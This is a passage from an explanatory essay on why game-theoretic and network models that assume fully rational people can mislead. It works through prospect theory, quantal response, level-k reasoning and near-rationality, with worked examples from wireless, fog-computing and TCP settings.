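# Why network and game-theoretic models fail when they assume fully rational people

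## What full rationality means in a game, and three ways to relax it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what other people decide. Economists use it to study markets and bargaining. Engineers use it to design networks, for example to price a data plan, share out radio channels or predict which computer an attacker will target. In many of these networks, people make some of the decisions. A phone owner decides whether to lend out an idle processor, a household decides when to run the washing machine, and a driver picks a road. A human-in-the-loop system is a technical system whose behaviour depends partly on choices people make while it runs.

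To predict what such a system will do, the designer must assume something about how the people in it choose. The usual assumption is that they are fully rational, meaning that they maximise expected utility without error and hold correct beliefs about what the others will do. Psychologists and experimental economists have been collecting evidence against this assumption since the 1950s, and some network researchers now argue that building on it is a mistake. Whether they are right depends on which part of the assumption fails, how badly, and whether the failure changes an outcome the designer cares about.

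### The rational model in one table

Ana and Ben sit in a café with two wireless access points, Fast and Slow. Each connects to one without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same one, they split its capacity and interfere with each other. The table gives their utilities (numbers for how much each values the outcome), with Ana's first.

| | Ben: Fast | Ben: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: Fast** | 2, 2 | 6, 4 |
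| **Ana: Slow** | 4, 6 | 1, 1 |

Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its true or believed probability. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to pick either access point. Her expected utility is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4 from Fast and ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 from Slow. Fast is her best response, the action with the highest expected utility given what she expects Ben to do.

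A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. This table has two obvious equilibria, in which either Ana or Ben picks Fast and the other picks Slow. In a third, each randomises and picks Fast with probability 5/7, about 71%. Both access points then have the same expected payoff for each person, 22/7, so neither can gain by changing.

If Ben reasons exactly as Ana did, both connect to Fast and get 2, and each would have done better on Slow. Both did the arithmetic correctly and maximised expected utility, but on a belief that turned out to be wrong. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) make the general point in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that rational choice alone does not get players to an equilibrium, and that game theorists must also require each player's beliefs to match what the others actually do.

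### What "fully rational" contains

Full rationality therefore involves at least three assumptions: people have preferences consistent enough for one utility function to describe, they always choose the best option under that function, and they predict the other players correctly. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as the café example shows for beliefs, and each failure requires a different change to the model.

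A fully rational agent can be risk neutral, caring only about the average payoff, or risk averse. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) define a risk-averse person as one who prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. In expected utility theory, this means the person's utility function flattens as money grows. One of their sample questions offers a choice between a 50% chance of 1,000, worth 500 on average, and 450 for sure. Someone whose utility is the square root of money values the gamble at ½ × 31.6 = 15.8 and the sure 450 at 21.2, so it is rational for them to take the 450.

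A designer who uses money or megabits directly as payoffs assumes that people are risk-neutral as well as rational. If real users then behave differently than the model predicts, the designer should first question the shape of the utility function, because a curved one may be the only change the model needs.

### Why a network designer should care

Maghsudi and Davy (2020) make the general argument in *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making With Application to the Internet of Everything*. ("Internet of Everything" means networks that join devices, people, data and processes.) Some of the applications they discuss resemble markets. Idle phones could compute for their neighbours, relay their messages or pass them energy, but the owner gives up battery and bandwidth and will want something in return. To decide what to offer, the designer has to know what the owner wants and how they make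 decisions. Maghsudi and Davy think a workable incentive scheme is implausible without that knowledge.

Other applications depend on coordination more than on payment. Phones can store popular files and hand them to each other on request, but this only helps if they don't all store the same file. Self-driving cars have to share the road with human drivers. In these applications the designer has to predict actions, and if the model predicts the wrong ones, the machines will coordinate around actions that don't happen. Maghsudi and Davy conclude that assuming everyone is fully rational is "a pitfall of traditional models".

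This argument about what designers need to know seems hard to dispute, but it is less clearly an argument about irrationality. A designer who underestimates how much a perfectly rational owner values a full battery will also set a useless price. Irrationality would be a distinct problem if it produced behaviour that no adjustment of the owner's utility function could capture. Maghsudi and Davy do not demonstrate such behaviour; their worked example simulates a price negotiation with artificial noise in the responses. Evidence of it has to come from laboratory experiments.

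They also survey only models of one-off, simultaneous decisions, or of settings that change too fast for anyone to learn. Where the available choices stay the same and data accumulate, they would use a behavioural model only as a starting guess or a baseline, and then rely on a learning method.

### Two choices that no utility function fits

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of expected utility in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with two problems and moderate sums. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

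| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | A: 2,500 with probability 0.33; 2,400 with probability 0.66; nothing with probability 0.01 | 18% |
| | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Problem 2 | C: 2,500 with probability 0.33; otherwise nothing | 83% |
| | D: 2,400 with probability 0.34; otherwise nothing | 17% |

Most people chose B and then C, and each choice looks sensible on its own. We can write out what these choices imply for any utility function u.

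Preferring B to A means

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides:

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring C to D means

0.33 u(2,500) + 0.67 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400) + 0.66 u(0).

Subtract 0.66 u(0) from both sides:

0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400).

The second and fourth lines contradict each other, so nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both B and C. Risk aversion cannot resolve the contradiction, because the derivation makes no assumption about the shape of u. A risk-neutral person would choose A (average 2,409 against 2,400) and C (825 against 816), while a sufficiently risk-averse person would choose B and D.

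Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 0.66 chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility, removing the same thing from both options can't change which is better. But it did change which one the respondents preferred, because it turned B from a certainty into a gamble, while A was already a gamble and only became a worse one. Kahneman and Tversky call this the certainty effect.

Perhaps people just slipped? Suppose everyone had a consistent utility function and sometimes ticked the wrong box. Anyone who truly prefers B must also truly prefer D, so (leaving aside people who are exactly indifferent) only one of the two popular answers, B and C, can be right for any given person. If people tick their preferred option at least half the time, the shares for B and C can add up to 150% on average at the very most. They added up to 165%. With 72 respondents that isn't a huge margin, but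 it points to the preferences and away from carelessness. (Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% made both majority choices. That is a little under the 65% that the two shares force if the same 72 people answered both problems. Either figure is a majority.)

The more obvious worry, which Kahneman and Tversky raise themselves, is that no money changed hands. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a similar pair of problems to 156 money managers, with hypothetical payoffs of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% made the forbidden pair of choices. In a parallel study of 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the students real money according to one of their choices. Of the 98 students, 46% made the forbidden pair, more than made any other. Tversky and Kahneman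 read the wider literature as showing that all the main violations occur both with and without real payment, though the payments were mostly small next to the subjects' incomes.

### Changing the utility function

If the model gets people's preferences wrong, the natural fix is to replace expected utility with another way of scoring options and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Network researchers turn most readily to prospect theory, which changes expected utility in two ways.

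Prospect theory scores outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of 70 people to imagine they had been given 1,000, then choose between another 500 for sure and a 50% chance of another 1,000. They asked a second group of 68 to imagine they had been given 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. The two problems are identical in final wealth, but 84% of the first group chose the sure gain, while 69% of the second group gambled.

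Tversky and Kahneman give the value function a simple form:

v(x) = x^r for a gain, and v(x) = −L(−x)^r for a loss.

Because the exponent r is below 1, each additional unit counts for less than the one before. L measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Their median estimates were r = 0.88 and L = 2.25.

Suppose a phone owner has even odds of losing 10 cents' worth of battery or earning 15 cents, for an average gain of 2.5 cents. The owner values the gain at 15^0.88 = 10.8 and the loss at −2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.1. With equal weights, the offer has a negative value, so the owner declines.

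Those medians come from 25 graduate students who each attended three one-hour sessions, and designers should probably not treat them as physical constants. When the experimenters asked directly what gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the median answer was $202, whereas the formula gives about $250 with r = 0.88, L = 2.25 and equal weights. The correlation between a subject's answers to the same question on different days averaged only 0.55.

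The second change is to the probabilities. A decision weight w(p) takes the place of p. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a form with one parameter from assumptions about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 this is w(p) = p, the expected utility case. As α falls, the curve rises above p for small probabilities and drops below it for large ones. It always crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, about 0.37, where its slope equals α. With α = 0.65, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.067 and a 99% chance gets 0.951. So people treat a remote possibility as several times likelier than it is, and they discount a near-certainty by much more than its 1% chance of not happening.

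That is enough to account for the Allais problem. The 1992 version of the theory weights cumulative probabilities. In option A, the weight on 2,400 is the weight of getting at least 2,400, w(0.99), minus the weight of getting more than 2,400, w(0.33). With v(2,400) set to 1, and α = 0.65 and r = 0.88 as before, A is worth 0.964 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.356 and D is worth 0.350. The theory therefore predicts B and C, the options the respondents favored.

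Weighting and curvature together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, which appears in the median responses of their 25 students. The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. They treated a 5% chance of losing $100 like a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance like a sure loss of $84. So they took risks on unlikely gains and likely losses, but avoided risk on likely gains and unlikely losses. No single label such as "risk averse" describes this behavior, which makes it hard to correct a rational model with one extra coefficient.

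The reference point is the main weakness when applying this model to networks. Kahneman and Tversky say it is usually what the person has now, but that wording and expectations can shift it. This is manageable for a gamble on a questionnaire. For someone on a mobile data plan, the reference point could be last month's bill, the advertised speed or a neighbour's speed, so the modeller has some freedom to choose the result by choosing the reference point.

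A different way to change the utility function is to let people care about what others get. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose inequity aversion. For two people, the one who receives x while the other receives y has utility

U = x − e·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0),

where e is the dislike of having less (envy, roughly) and g the dislike of having more (guilt), with e at least as large as g. Say an operator earns 10 from traffic that a phone relays, and offers the owner 2. Accepting gives the owner 2 − 6e and refusing gives 0, so an owner with e above one third turns down free money. Raise the offer to 3 and only owners with e above three quarters still refuse.

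People do behave somewhat like this. *Fehr-Schmidt inequality aversion*, an online tutorial on the model, puts the average gift at 20 to 30% when one person divides a sum and the other has no say. With two people the formula is linear in the split, so someone with g below one half should give nothing and someone with g above one half should give exactly half. An average in between has to come from a mixture of types. Fehr and Schmidt use this mixture to explain why people press their advantage in competitive markets but hold back in one-to-one bargaining. In their account, the setting determines whether the selfish types or the fair ones drive the result. The selfish model may therefore work well enough for a large anonymous market in spare bandwidth, but it may fail when an operator bargains with one phone owner at a time.

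Maghsudi and Davy list social preferences among the explanations of non-rational behaviour, but they point out that players with these preferences make no mistakes. These players choose best responses to payoffs that include fairness. They can be fully rational by the definition used here, and the error is in the designer's guess about what they want.

### Changing the response rule

Another way to relax full rationality is to leave people's preferences unchanged but let them make errors. A crude model assumes they play the equilibrium with some high probability and otherwise pick at random. Maghsudi and Davy report that this fits behaviour poorly because people's errors are systematic. People make errors that lead to small losses much more often than errors that lead to large ones.

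Quantal response builds that in. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to psychologists who asked subjects which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Subjects were reliable when the difference was large and erratic when it was small. Put expected utility in place of brightness and the usual formula, the logit, gives the probability of action a as

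P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′)),

with the sum running over all the available actions. The precision λ sets how strongly choices follow utility. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows without limit they approach exact best response.

In the café example, Ana believes Ben is equally likely to be on either access point, so her expected payoff is 4 from Fast and 2.5 from Slow. She picks Fast 82% of the time with λ = 1 and 57% of the time with λ = 0.2.

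The precision parameter λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the same λ describes a far more careful person, so we can't assume without checking that an estimate from a game played for cents holds in one played for euros.

That is one person's response to a fixed belief, but in a game Ben errs too, and Ana may allow for it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define an equilibrium in which everyone responds with this kind of noise and everyone's beliefs match the others' noisy choices. If Ben picks Fast with probability p, Ana's expected payoff from Fast minus her expected payoff from Slow is 5 − 7p. When both use λ = 1, the equilibrium satisfies p = 1/(1 + exp(−(5 − 7p))), which gives p of about 0.64. As λ rises, p rises towards 5/7, its value in the randomised Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with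 McKelvey and Palfrey's proof that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the error vanishes.

A serious objection to the theory is that its general version can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game written as a payoff table, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. A good fit would then be no evidence for the theory. Goeree and colleagues reply that this freedom comes from how the noise is specified. Quantal response can be written as exact maximisation of utilities with random disturbances added. If the modeller may give each action its own kind of disturbance, a worse action can have one that is usually large and positive, and people will seem to prefer it. If the disturbances must instead be independent and identically distributed, then when there are two actions, the better one must get at least half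 the choices. Nearly every application, including the logit, makes this assumption. The reply looks sound, but it means that the theory's predictive content depends on an assumption about noise that modellers tend to adopt because it is standard.

Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often attribute the noise to things the analyst can't observe than to human error. For example, Ana may choose Slow because she is sitting next to it. A fitted λ then reflects both the modeller's ignorance, which calls for better data, and the user's carelessness, which calls for a more forgiving design.

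Departures from Nash equilibrium can reflect more than noise. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In experiments, players' choice frequencies regularly differ from the equilibrium ones. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) fitted such data very well with a model that combines risk aversion and quantal response. Its estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices, which is some evidence that the model was picking up a real trait.

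How well exact best response predicts behaviour seems to depend on the payoffs. In *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran a series of games that subjects played only once. For each game, they found one set of payoffs where Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour well and another where it was far off. A designer who validates a rational model at one price therefore learns little about how well it will predict behaviour at another.

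### Changing the depth of reasoning

The remaining assumption is correct beliefs, and the standard test for it is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, say two thirds. Nobody should guess above 67, since the target can't be higher than that. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 45, and repeating the reasoning keeps lowering the limit toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

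Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. The average first guess was 36.73 when the fraction was two thirds and 27.05 when it was one half. No one in those sessions chose 0 as their first guess.

The guesses followed a pattern, though. A player who expects the others to average 50 will guess 50p, where p is the fraction. A player one step ahead expects the others to guess that and multiplies by p again. After n steps the guess is 50pⁿ, so when p is two thirds, the guesses are 33, 22, 15 and so on. Almost half of Nagel's subjects chose numbers close to the one-step or two-step guess, and only 6 to 10% went three steps or further.

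Zero, the equilibrium guess, would also have been a bad guess. With the fraction at one half, the winning number averaged about 13.5, so the two-step guess of 12.5 was only about 1 away. Someone who completely understands both the game and the other players should therefore guess about 13. This means that people's guesses don't clearly show how well they can reason. A person may stop at two steps because the third is too hard, or because they doubt that anyone else will take it.

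Level-k reasoning turns these steps into a general model. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-k player chooses the best response to a level-(k − 1) player. In the café, a level-1 user picks Fast (4 against 2.5), a level-2 user expects that and picks Slow, and the prediction keeps alternating with each higher level.

Camerer and colleagues object to that sort of cycling, and to the odd belief behind it, that everyone else is exactly one step behind. In their cognitive hierarchy model a step-k player thinks the others are spread over all the lower steps. The share of people at step k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ,

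f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

and a step-k player believes that the share at each lower step h is f(h) divided by f(0) + … + f(k − 1). So the player has the proportions right among less sophisticated people, and wrongly assumes that nobody thinks as hard or harder.

With τ = 1.5 and a fraction of two thirds, a step-1 player guesses 33.3. A step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1, which gives an average guess of 40, so the player guesses 26.7. A level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.2.

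Camerer and colleagues find that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games reasonably well, and that the model fits better than Nash equilibrium in every data set they tried. The average choice in the two-thirds game varies a good deal with who is playing. A group of chief executives averaged 37.9, US high-school students 32.5, stock portfolio managers 24.3, and game theorists 19.1. In a variant with an equilibrium of 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person roughly doubled the estimated τ. Assuming a single τ for everyone is therefore optimistic, and a designer would want to estimate it from the actual users. The model fails outright in three matrix games from one of the data sets, where many subjects chose the Nash strategy although no number of thinking steps leads to it. Camerer and colleagues left those games out when they estimated a common τ for that data set.

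The approach appeals to network designers because it can also explain why the rational model sometimes works. In a market entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, which is similar to many people choosing an access point. The number who enter closely follows capacity, even when people are playing for the first time and can't communicate. Camerer and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying of such results that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In their model, people who think further ahead fill the gaps that others leave, so total entry is near equilibrium even though hardly anyone holds equilibrium beliefs. The model also reproduces the remaining errors, with too many people entering when capacity is small and too few when it is large.

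Repetition also brings play closer to equilibrium. When the same group plays the guessing game several times, the average drops towards 0. Nagel found that people were not reasoning more deeply by the fourth round. The most common depth was still two steps, and the guesses fell because each round started from the previous round's average. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), reports that people's initial responses often deviate from equilibrium in systematic ways and that level-k models often predict them better, while learning can bring people to equilibrium later. Equilibrium may therefore be a better prediction for a daily commute than for a one-off security incident.

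### Telling the models apart, and combining them

In the café, the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 predicts that 64% of users pick Fast: half of those at step 0, everyone at step 1, no one at step 2, and everyone from step 3 up. Quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1 gave the same total, but it assumes that people predict each other correctly and make errors when choosing. In the cognitive hierarchy, about 78% of people choose without error but misjudge each other, and the remaining 22%, at step 0, pick at random. Counting connections in this café could not distinguish the two models. That would require changing the payoffs or asking people what they expected, so a good fit in one setting is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it.

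A modeller can use both. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer do so in a model where people respond with logit noise and differ in their precision and in their beliefs about others' precision. Maghsudi and Davy say that adding quantal response to level-k usually improves prediction and requires one more parameter. Camerer and colleagues had found that it generally improved the fit "only a little" in the games they studied. Noise can also be combined with prospect theory. Stott (2006) tested 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule on experimental data, and the best one used a power value function, Prelec's weighting function and a logit choice rule.

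Prospect theory and level-k are harder to combine. Maghsudi and Davy see a tension between them and find no obvious satisfactory way to resolve it. A level-k player predicts what the others will do by assuming they have the same utility function as she does. But the psychology behind prospect theory suggests that people are unaware of the biases it describes, both in their own reasoning and in other people's. Suppose Ana overweights small probabilities. If she predicts Ben's choice with a formula that includes his overweighting, she knows about a bias she is supposed to be unaware of. If she treats him as an unbiased maximiser, she is no longer assuming he has her utility function, and the designer needs a second one for her model of Ben.

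Ana may be able to get around this problem by predicting Ben from what she would do in his position. Her prediction would then reflect her own overweighting, without her needing to know about it. Formally, this is level-k with prospect-theory values at every step, so it needs no extra parameters. Whether people predict each other this way would have to be tested in experiments.

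## Selling spare computing power: small errors in a price negotiation

Maghsudi and Davy support their argument with one example. A user has a large, divisible computing job, and four nearby devices have processing power to spare. (Engineers call this fog computing because the work is done near the user, like fog near the ground, instead of in the distant cloud.) Each device announces a price per unit of work, the user decides how much to buy from each one, and the devices revise their prices. This repeats until nothing changes. In the simulation, small random errors in these decisions made the prices unstable.

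If that held generally, designers would have a serious problem, because hardly anyone can price their spare battery life to within 5%. The example is also the paper's only evidence that imperfect choices change an outcome, so it deserves a close look.

### The negotiation

Let c_m be the price device m charges per unit and r_m the amount of work it receives. The user's utility is

g = a Σ α_m log(β_m r_m) − Σ c_m r_m.

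The weights α_m and β_m reflect things like the distance to the device and the length of its queue, and the parameter a sets the value of the work relative to money. The logarithm makes each extra unit of offloaded work worth less than the one before, to reflect the longer delays and higher energy use that come with offloading more.

The user has a budget B and spends all of it. That fixes the total payment, so the user only has to decide how to divide it. The best division is

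r_m = Bα_m / (c_m Σα),

where Σα adds up the weights of all four devices. On the other side, device m has a gain of

κ_m (c_m − c_m^L) r_m,

where c_m^L is what a unit of work costs the device, for example in energy, and κ_m is a "price-regulatory constant" above 0 and at most 1.

Maghsudi and Davy first ran the negotiation with exact best responses, and prices and demands settled. They then added a uniform random error, of up to 5% in one run and up to 10% in another, to every best response on both sides. They report "dramatic instability", slower convergence and a less efficient system. When they had each player act on the running average of all the best responses it had computed so far, this largely restored stability, even with the 10% errors.

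### The algebra gives no equilibrium price

Multiplying the demand formula by the price, c_m, gives the user's spending on device m, which is Bα_m/Σα whatever the device charges. Suppose the budget is 12 cents, the four weights are equal, a unit of work costs the device 1 cent and κ is 1.

| Price per unit | Units sold | Revenue | Cost of the work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
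| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The device always does better by charging more, because it collects the same 3 cents for less work. Its gain approaches 3 cents but never reaches a maximum, so no price is a best response and the game as written has no Nash equilibrium.

The paper nevertheless gives a condition for the equilibrium price:

r_m + κ_m (c_m − c_m^L) ∂r_m/∂c_m = 0.

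Substituting the demand formula reduces the printed condition to c_m = κ_m (c_m − c_m^L), or c_m = −κ_m c_m^L / (1 − κ_m). The price is negative when κ_m is below 1, and there is no solution when κ_m equals 1. The condition also doesn't follow from the gain function. κ_m multiplies the whole gain there, so it should cancel when the device chooses its best price, but in the printed condition it multiplies only one of the two terms.

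Letting the user keep part of the budget doesn't help, because a user with a large enough budget still spends aα_m on each device, whatever the price. The logarithm causes the problem by making demand inversely proportional to price. If the user instead valued r_m units at 2√r_m and had money to spare, they would buy 1/c_m² units, and the device's best price would be twice its unit cost. A price cap would also produce an equilibrium, with every device charging the cap. Both repairs are easy, but Maghsudi and Davy make neither.

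The paper supports its convergence claim by referring to a method like the one in an earlier paper on two-hop wireless transmission, but no such method can establish convergence to an equilibrium that doesn't exist. The claims that prices settle, that errors disrupt them and that averaging steadies them therefore rest on the simulation alone, and the paper doesn't state the rule the simulated devices used to revise their prices.

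The user's demand for work from each device depends only on that device's current price, so an error in one round can affect the next only through the rule for revising prices. If errors did not carry over this way, errors of up to 10% on both sides would change the work a device receives by at most about 22%, and they would not build up.

Price and output adjustments can also be unstable when nobody makes mistakes. *Learning in Markets* (2021) proves that exact best responses can fail to settle with only two firms and one good. In its basic case, the buyers spend a fixed sum whatever the price, like the user here, but the firms choose quantities instead of prices. A small change in the firms' costs can completely change how that market evolves. Instability in a simulated market is therefore weak evidence of human irrationality.

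### Random errors and systematic ones

Averaging works well on the simulated errors because they push a price up as often as down and each round's error is independent of the last. A uniform error of up to 10% in either direction has a standard deviation of 5.8%, and the average of 100 independent ones has a standard deviation of 0.58%. But a running average adjusts slowly when the best response changes. If a device's best response is 1 cent for the first ten rounds and 2 cents from then on, its running average is 1.5 cents at round 20 and still only 1.9 cents at round 100.

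Maghsudi and Davy acknowledge that uniform noise is a poor model of people, whose errors are mostly systematic, and use it only to demonstrate an effect.

But if the errors were systematic, prices would settle at the wrong level. An owner who overestimates the cost of battery wear by 10% will do so again next round, and averaging a hundred prices that are each 10% too high gives a price that is 10% too high. So a designer can learn little from the instability or its cure about loss aversion or probability weighting, the biases with the best experimental support.

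Averaging does not always prevent instability. In fictitious play, a related and much older rule, each player best-responds to the average of the others' past actions. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that this rule converges in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching actions. The paper also gives an example of a game in which a small change in payoffs greatly changes long-run behaviour under fictitious play.

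### Errors that cost their maker almost nothing

A 10% error usually does little harm to the person who makes it. For example, a user who should spend 3 cents on each of four devices, but spends 3.3 cents on two and 2.7 cents on the other two, loses as much utility as they would from a half-percent budget cut. The utility curve is almost flat near the best choice, so small errors reduce utility very little and people have little reason to correct them.

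Economists call such behaviour near-rational. *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems* (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004) uses this idea to explain why real networks often differ from their Nash equilibria. The paper uses the ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by switching. When ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

The best-known setting that Christin and colleagues study is TCP, the protocol that governs how fast most computers send data over the Internet. A sender speeds up gradually and slows down sharply when it detects congestion. According to an earlier game-theoretic analysis, a selfish sender gains by speeding up faster than everyone else, and at the Nash equilibrium for one common version of TCP, all the senders in effect switch congestion control off. Congestion would then bring the Internet to a halt, which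 hasn't happened. In Christin and colleagues' model, n senders share a link of capacity c, and each can raise its rate of increase from the default of 1 to at most K + 1. No sender can gain more than cK/n by doing so, which is tiny when there are many senders, so everyone keeping the default is an ε-equilibrium for a small ε.

That gain is tiny compared with the link's capacity but large compared with what the sender had before. With 1,000 senders and K = 10, a cheat's share of the capacity rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so its traffic grows almost elevenfold. A sender who passes up that gain is hardly close to maximising. Christin and colleagues also mention, following the earlier analysis, that changing the protocol on one's own machine is technically difficult. This seems a better explanation of why senders don't cheat, and it would apply equally to a fully rational user.

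Their security case has a similar weakness. Each user chooses a level of protection between 0 and P and pays that amount for it. An attacker breaks into whichever machine has the lowest level, and its owner loses P instead. In the only Nash equilibrium everyone chooses P, because at any lower level somebody can do better by moving just above a neighbour. Protection levels in real networks vary widely. Christin and colleagues construct a random pattern covering the whole range from 0 to P, in which nobody could gain more than P/4 by switching. That is a quarter of the largest possible loss, which is large for a supposedly small error.

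Users are also better off in that pattern. With P = 100, a user expects to lose between 75 and 100, depending on the level chosen. At the Nash equilibrium everyone loses 100, because all the machines tie for the weakest and the attacker gets into every one. The utilities in Christin and colleagues' model make this the worst result for users, although the paper treats it as potentially desirable, presumably because protection is at its highest.

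In their remaining case, n computers choose which direct links to maintain. Each link costs m, and fetching an item costs l for every hop it travels. If m is below l/n, every computer links to every other, and if m is above l/n, a star with one central computer is an equilibrium. Christin and colleagues say that any network is an ε-equilibrium when m is within ε of l/n, but their algebra supports this only for networks where every computer is within two hops of every other. In a chain of ten computers with l = 1 and m = 0.1, the one at the end could link to the sixth for 0.1 and save 2.2 in fetching costs (ignoring the cost of relaying other computers' requests). The narrower claim is still useful to a designer, because near the threshold, errors too small for anyone to care about can decide which of many compact networks forms.

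Christin and colleagues also mention auctions, where bidding slightly too high can cost a bidder less than bidding slightly too low. Bidders then all tend to bid too high, and the result can be surprisingly far from the Nash prediction even though each bidder is only slightly off.

### How other people's reactions change an error

A small error can stay small or grow, depending on how everyone else responds to it. Suppose two phone owners rent out their processors to the same customers. When one raises their price by 1 cent, the other's best response is to raise theirs by 0.8 cents. Both overestimate their costs and charge 1 cent more than they should. Each sees the other's higher price and adds 0.8 cents, then sees the next rise and adds 0.64 cents, and so on. Prices end up 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 cents too high.

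Now suppose two people share a wireless channel, and each sends 0.8 units less for every extra unit the other sends. If both tend to send 1 unit too many, their reactions to each other reduce the error to 1 − 0.8 + 0.64 − … ≈ 0.56 units each. In general, if each person changes their amount by b for every unit the other adds, an error e that both make becomes e/(1 − b). The error grows tenfold when b is 0.9 and shrinks by almost half when b is −0.9.

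In the wireless case, however, only the total traffic is protected from these errors. If one person tends to send 1 unit too many and the other 1 too few, each reaction drives them further apart, until one is 5 units over and the other 5 under. The total is still right, but the split is badly wrong. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* describes a similar pattern in larger groups. Random fluctuations around a competitive equilibrium grow with the number of players, make their utilities very unequal, and usually lower utility as well.

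Errors that reinforce each other can do far more damage across a large network. *The price of uncertainty for social consensus* (2025) models n people who each want to agree with their neighbours and may misjudge their own costs by a factor of up to 1 + ε. These mistakes can build on one another until the total cost has grown by a factor of the order of ε²n², provided ε isn't too small for the size of the network. This is a worst case that requires an unlucky network and an unlucky order of moves, so designers can't rule it out, but it gives them little indication of what to expect.

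### Exact planning with slightly different models

People can also optimise perfectly and still disrupt each other's plans. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each calculate in advance an exact Nash equilibrium of a slightly different version of the game, then commit to their own part of it. Each player's best action is a weighted sum of the others' actions plus an outside influence, such as expected demand. The game-to-real gap is a player's actual cost minus the cost they predicted.

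Ferguson and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, no matter how closely the players' forecasts agree. Their proof uses three players in a ring, each of whom reacts to one neighbour with strength γ, much like the phone owners above. Suppose each player forecasts an influence of 0.9 on themselves and 1 on each of the others. At γ = 0.9, a player predicts a benefit of 46.4 and gets 0.6 less. At γ = 0.99, the predicted benefit is 4,669 and the shortfall is 6.4. The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the theorem is less alarming than it sounds for a designer who cares about proportions, because the predicted benefit grows much faster and the shortfall drops from 1.3% of it to 0.14%.

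Disagreement about the links looks more dangerous. In a second ring, each player thinks the link that affects them is a little weaker than the others believe. If the difference is about 7%, the paper's formulas imply that one player gets a benefit about 26% off the prediction, while the other two get exactly what they predicted. Under the theorem as stated, every player should have a large gap, but only one does in this example.

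Ferguson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap when forecasts differ. The limit is proportional to the size of the disagreement, and it becomes very loose when the players' reactions feed back on themselves almost in full. In simulations of random networks with weaker links, larger disagreements made the surprises vary more, and some players did better than they had predicted.

The most central player is also not always the one whose situation another player most needs to know about. In a network of ten, player 4 loses 3.11 by misjudging the influence on player 5, who is the most central by a standard measure, but loses 3.78 by making the same mistake about player 3, who is less central. The loss depends on how far the two players' effects overlap in the network, so a designer who has money to investigate only one participant shouldn't automatically pick the most central.

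### Adding links to make up for imprecise choices

Reinforcement can also keep people coordinated. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) models a network in which each agent decides whether to join a collective task. An agent that joins gets 1 − θ for each neighbour that also joins and loses θ for each neighbour that doesn't, where θ is the difficulty of the task. An agent that stays out gets 0. For θ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins and another in which everyone stays out. From time to time, a randomly chosen agent looks at its neighbours' choices and revises its own using the logit rule with precision β.

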